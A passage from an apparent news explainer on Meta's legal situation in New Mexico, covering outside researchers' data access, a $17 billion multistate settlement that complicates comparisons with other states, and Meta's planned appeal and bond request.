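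Outside researchers may be able to fill some of the gap. Meta must maintain its data library for these researchers, and university review boards, not Meta, will decide who qualifies and which projects have merit. Nobody set a target for depression or sleep, although the state survey already includes questions about both.

A settlement that Meta announced on August 26 makes it harder to test the new rules by comparing New Mexico with other states. Searchlight New Mexico's *Meta settles with 52 AGs for $17B* reports that the $17 billion agreement with 52 attorneys general includes many of the same measures. Florida is the only other state outside the settlement, according to Newsday. If a court approves it, teenagers almost everywhere in the country will get nighttime restrictions and hidden likes at about the same time. That may be good for them, but it would leave researchers with very few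 teenagers to use as a comparison group.

Meta says it will appeal. As of August 26, it had not filed, but it had asked to post a $1.8 billion bond so that the state could not collect the money in the meantime. Appeals in New Mexico civil cases are typically due within 30 days of the ruling. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period for its new duties will pause until the appeal is over.
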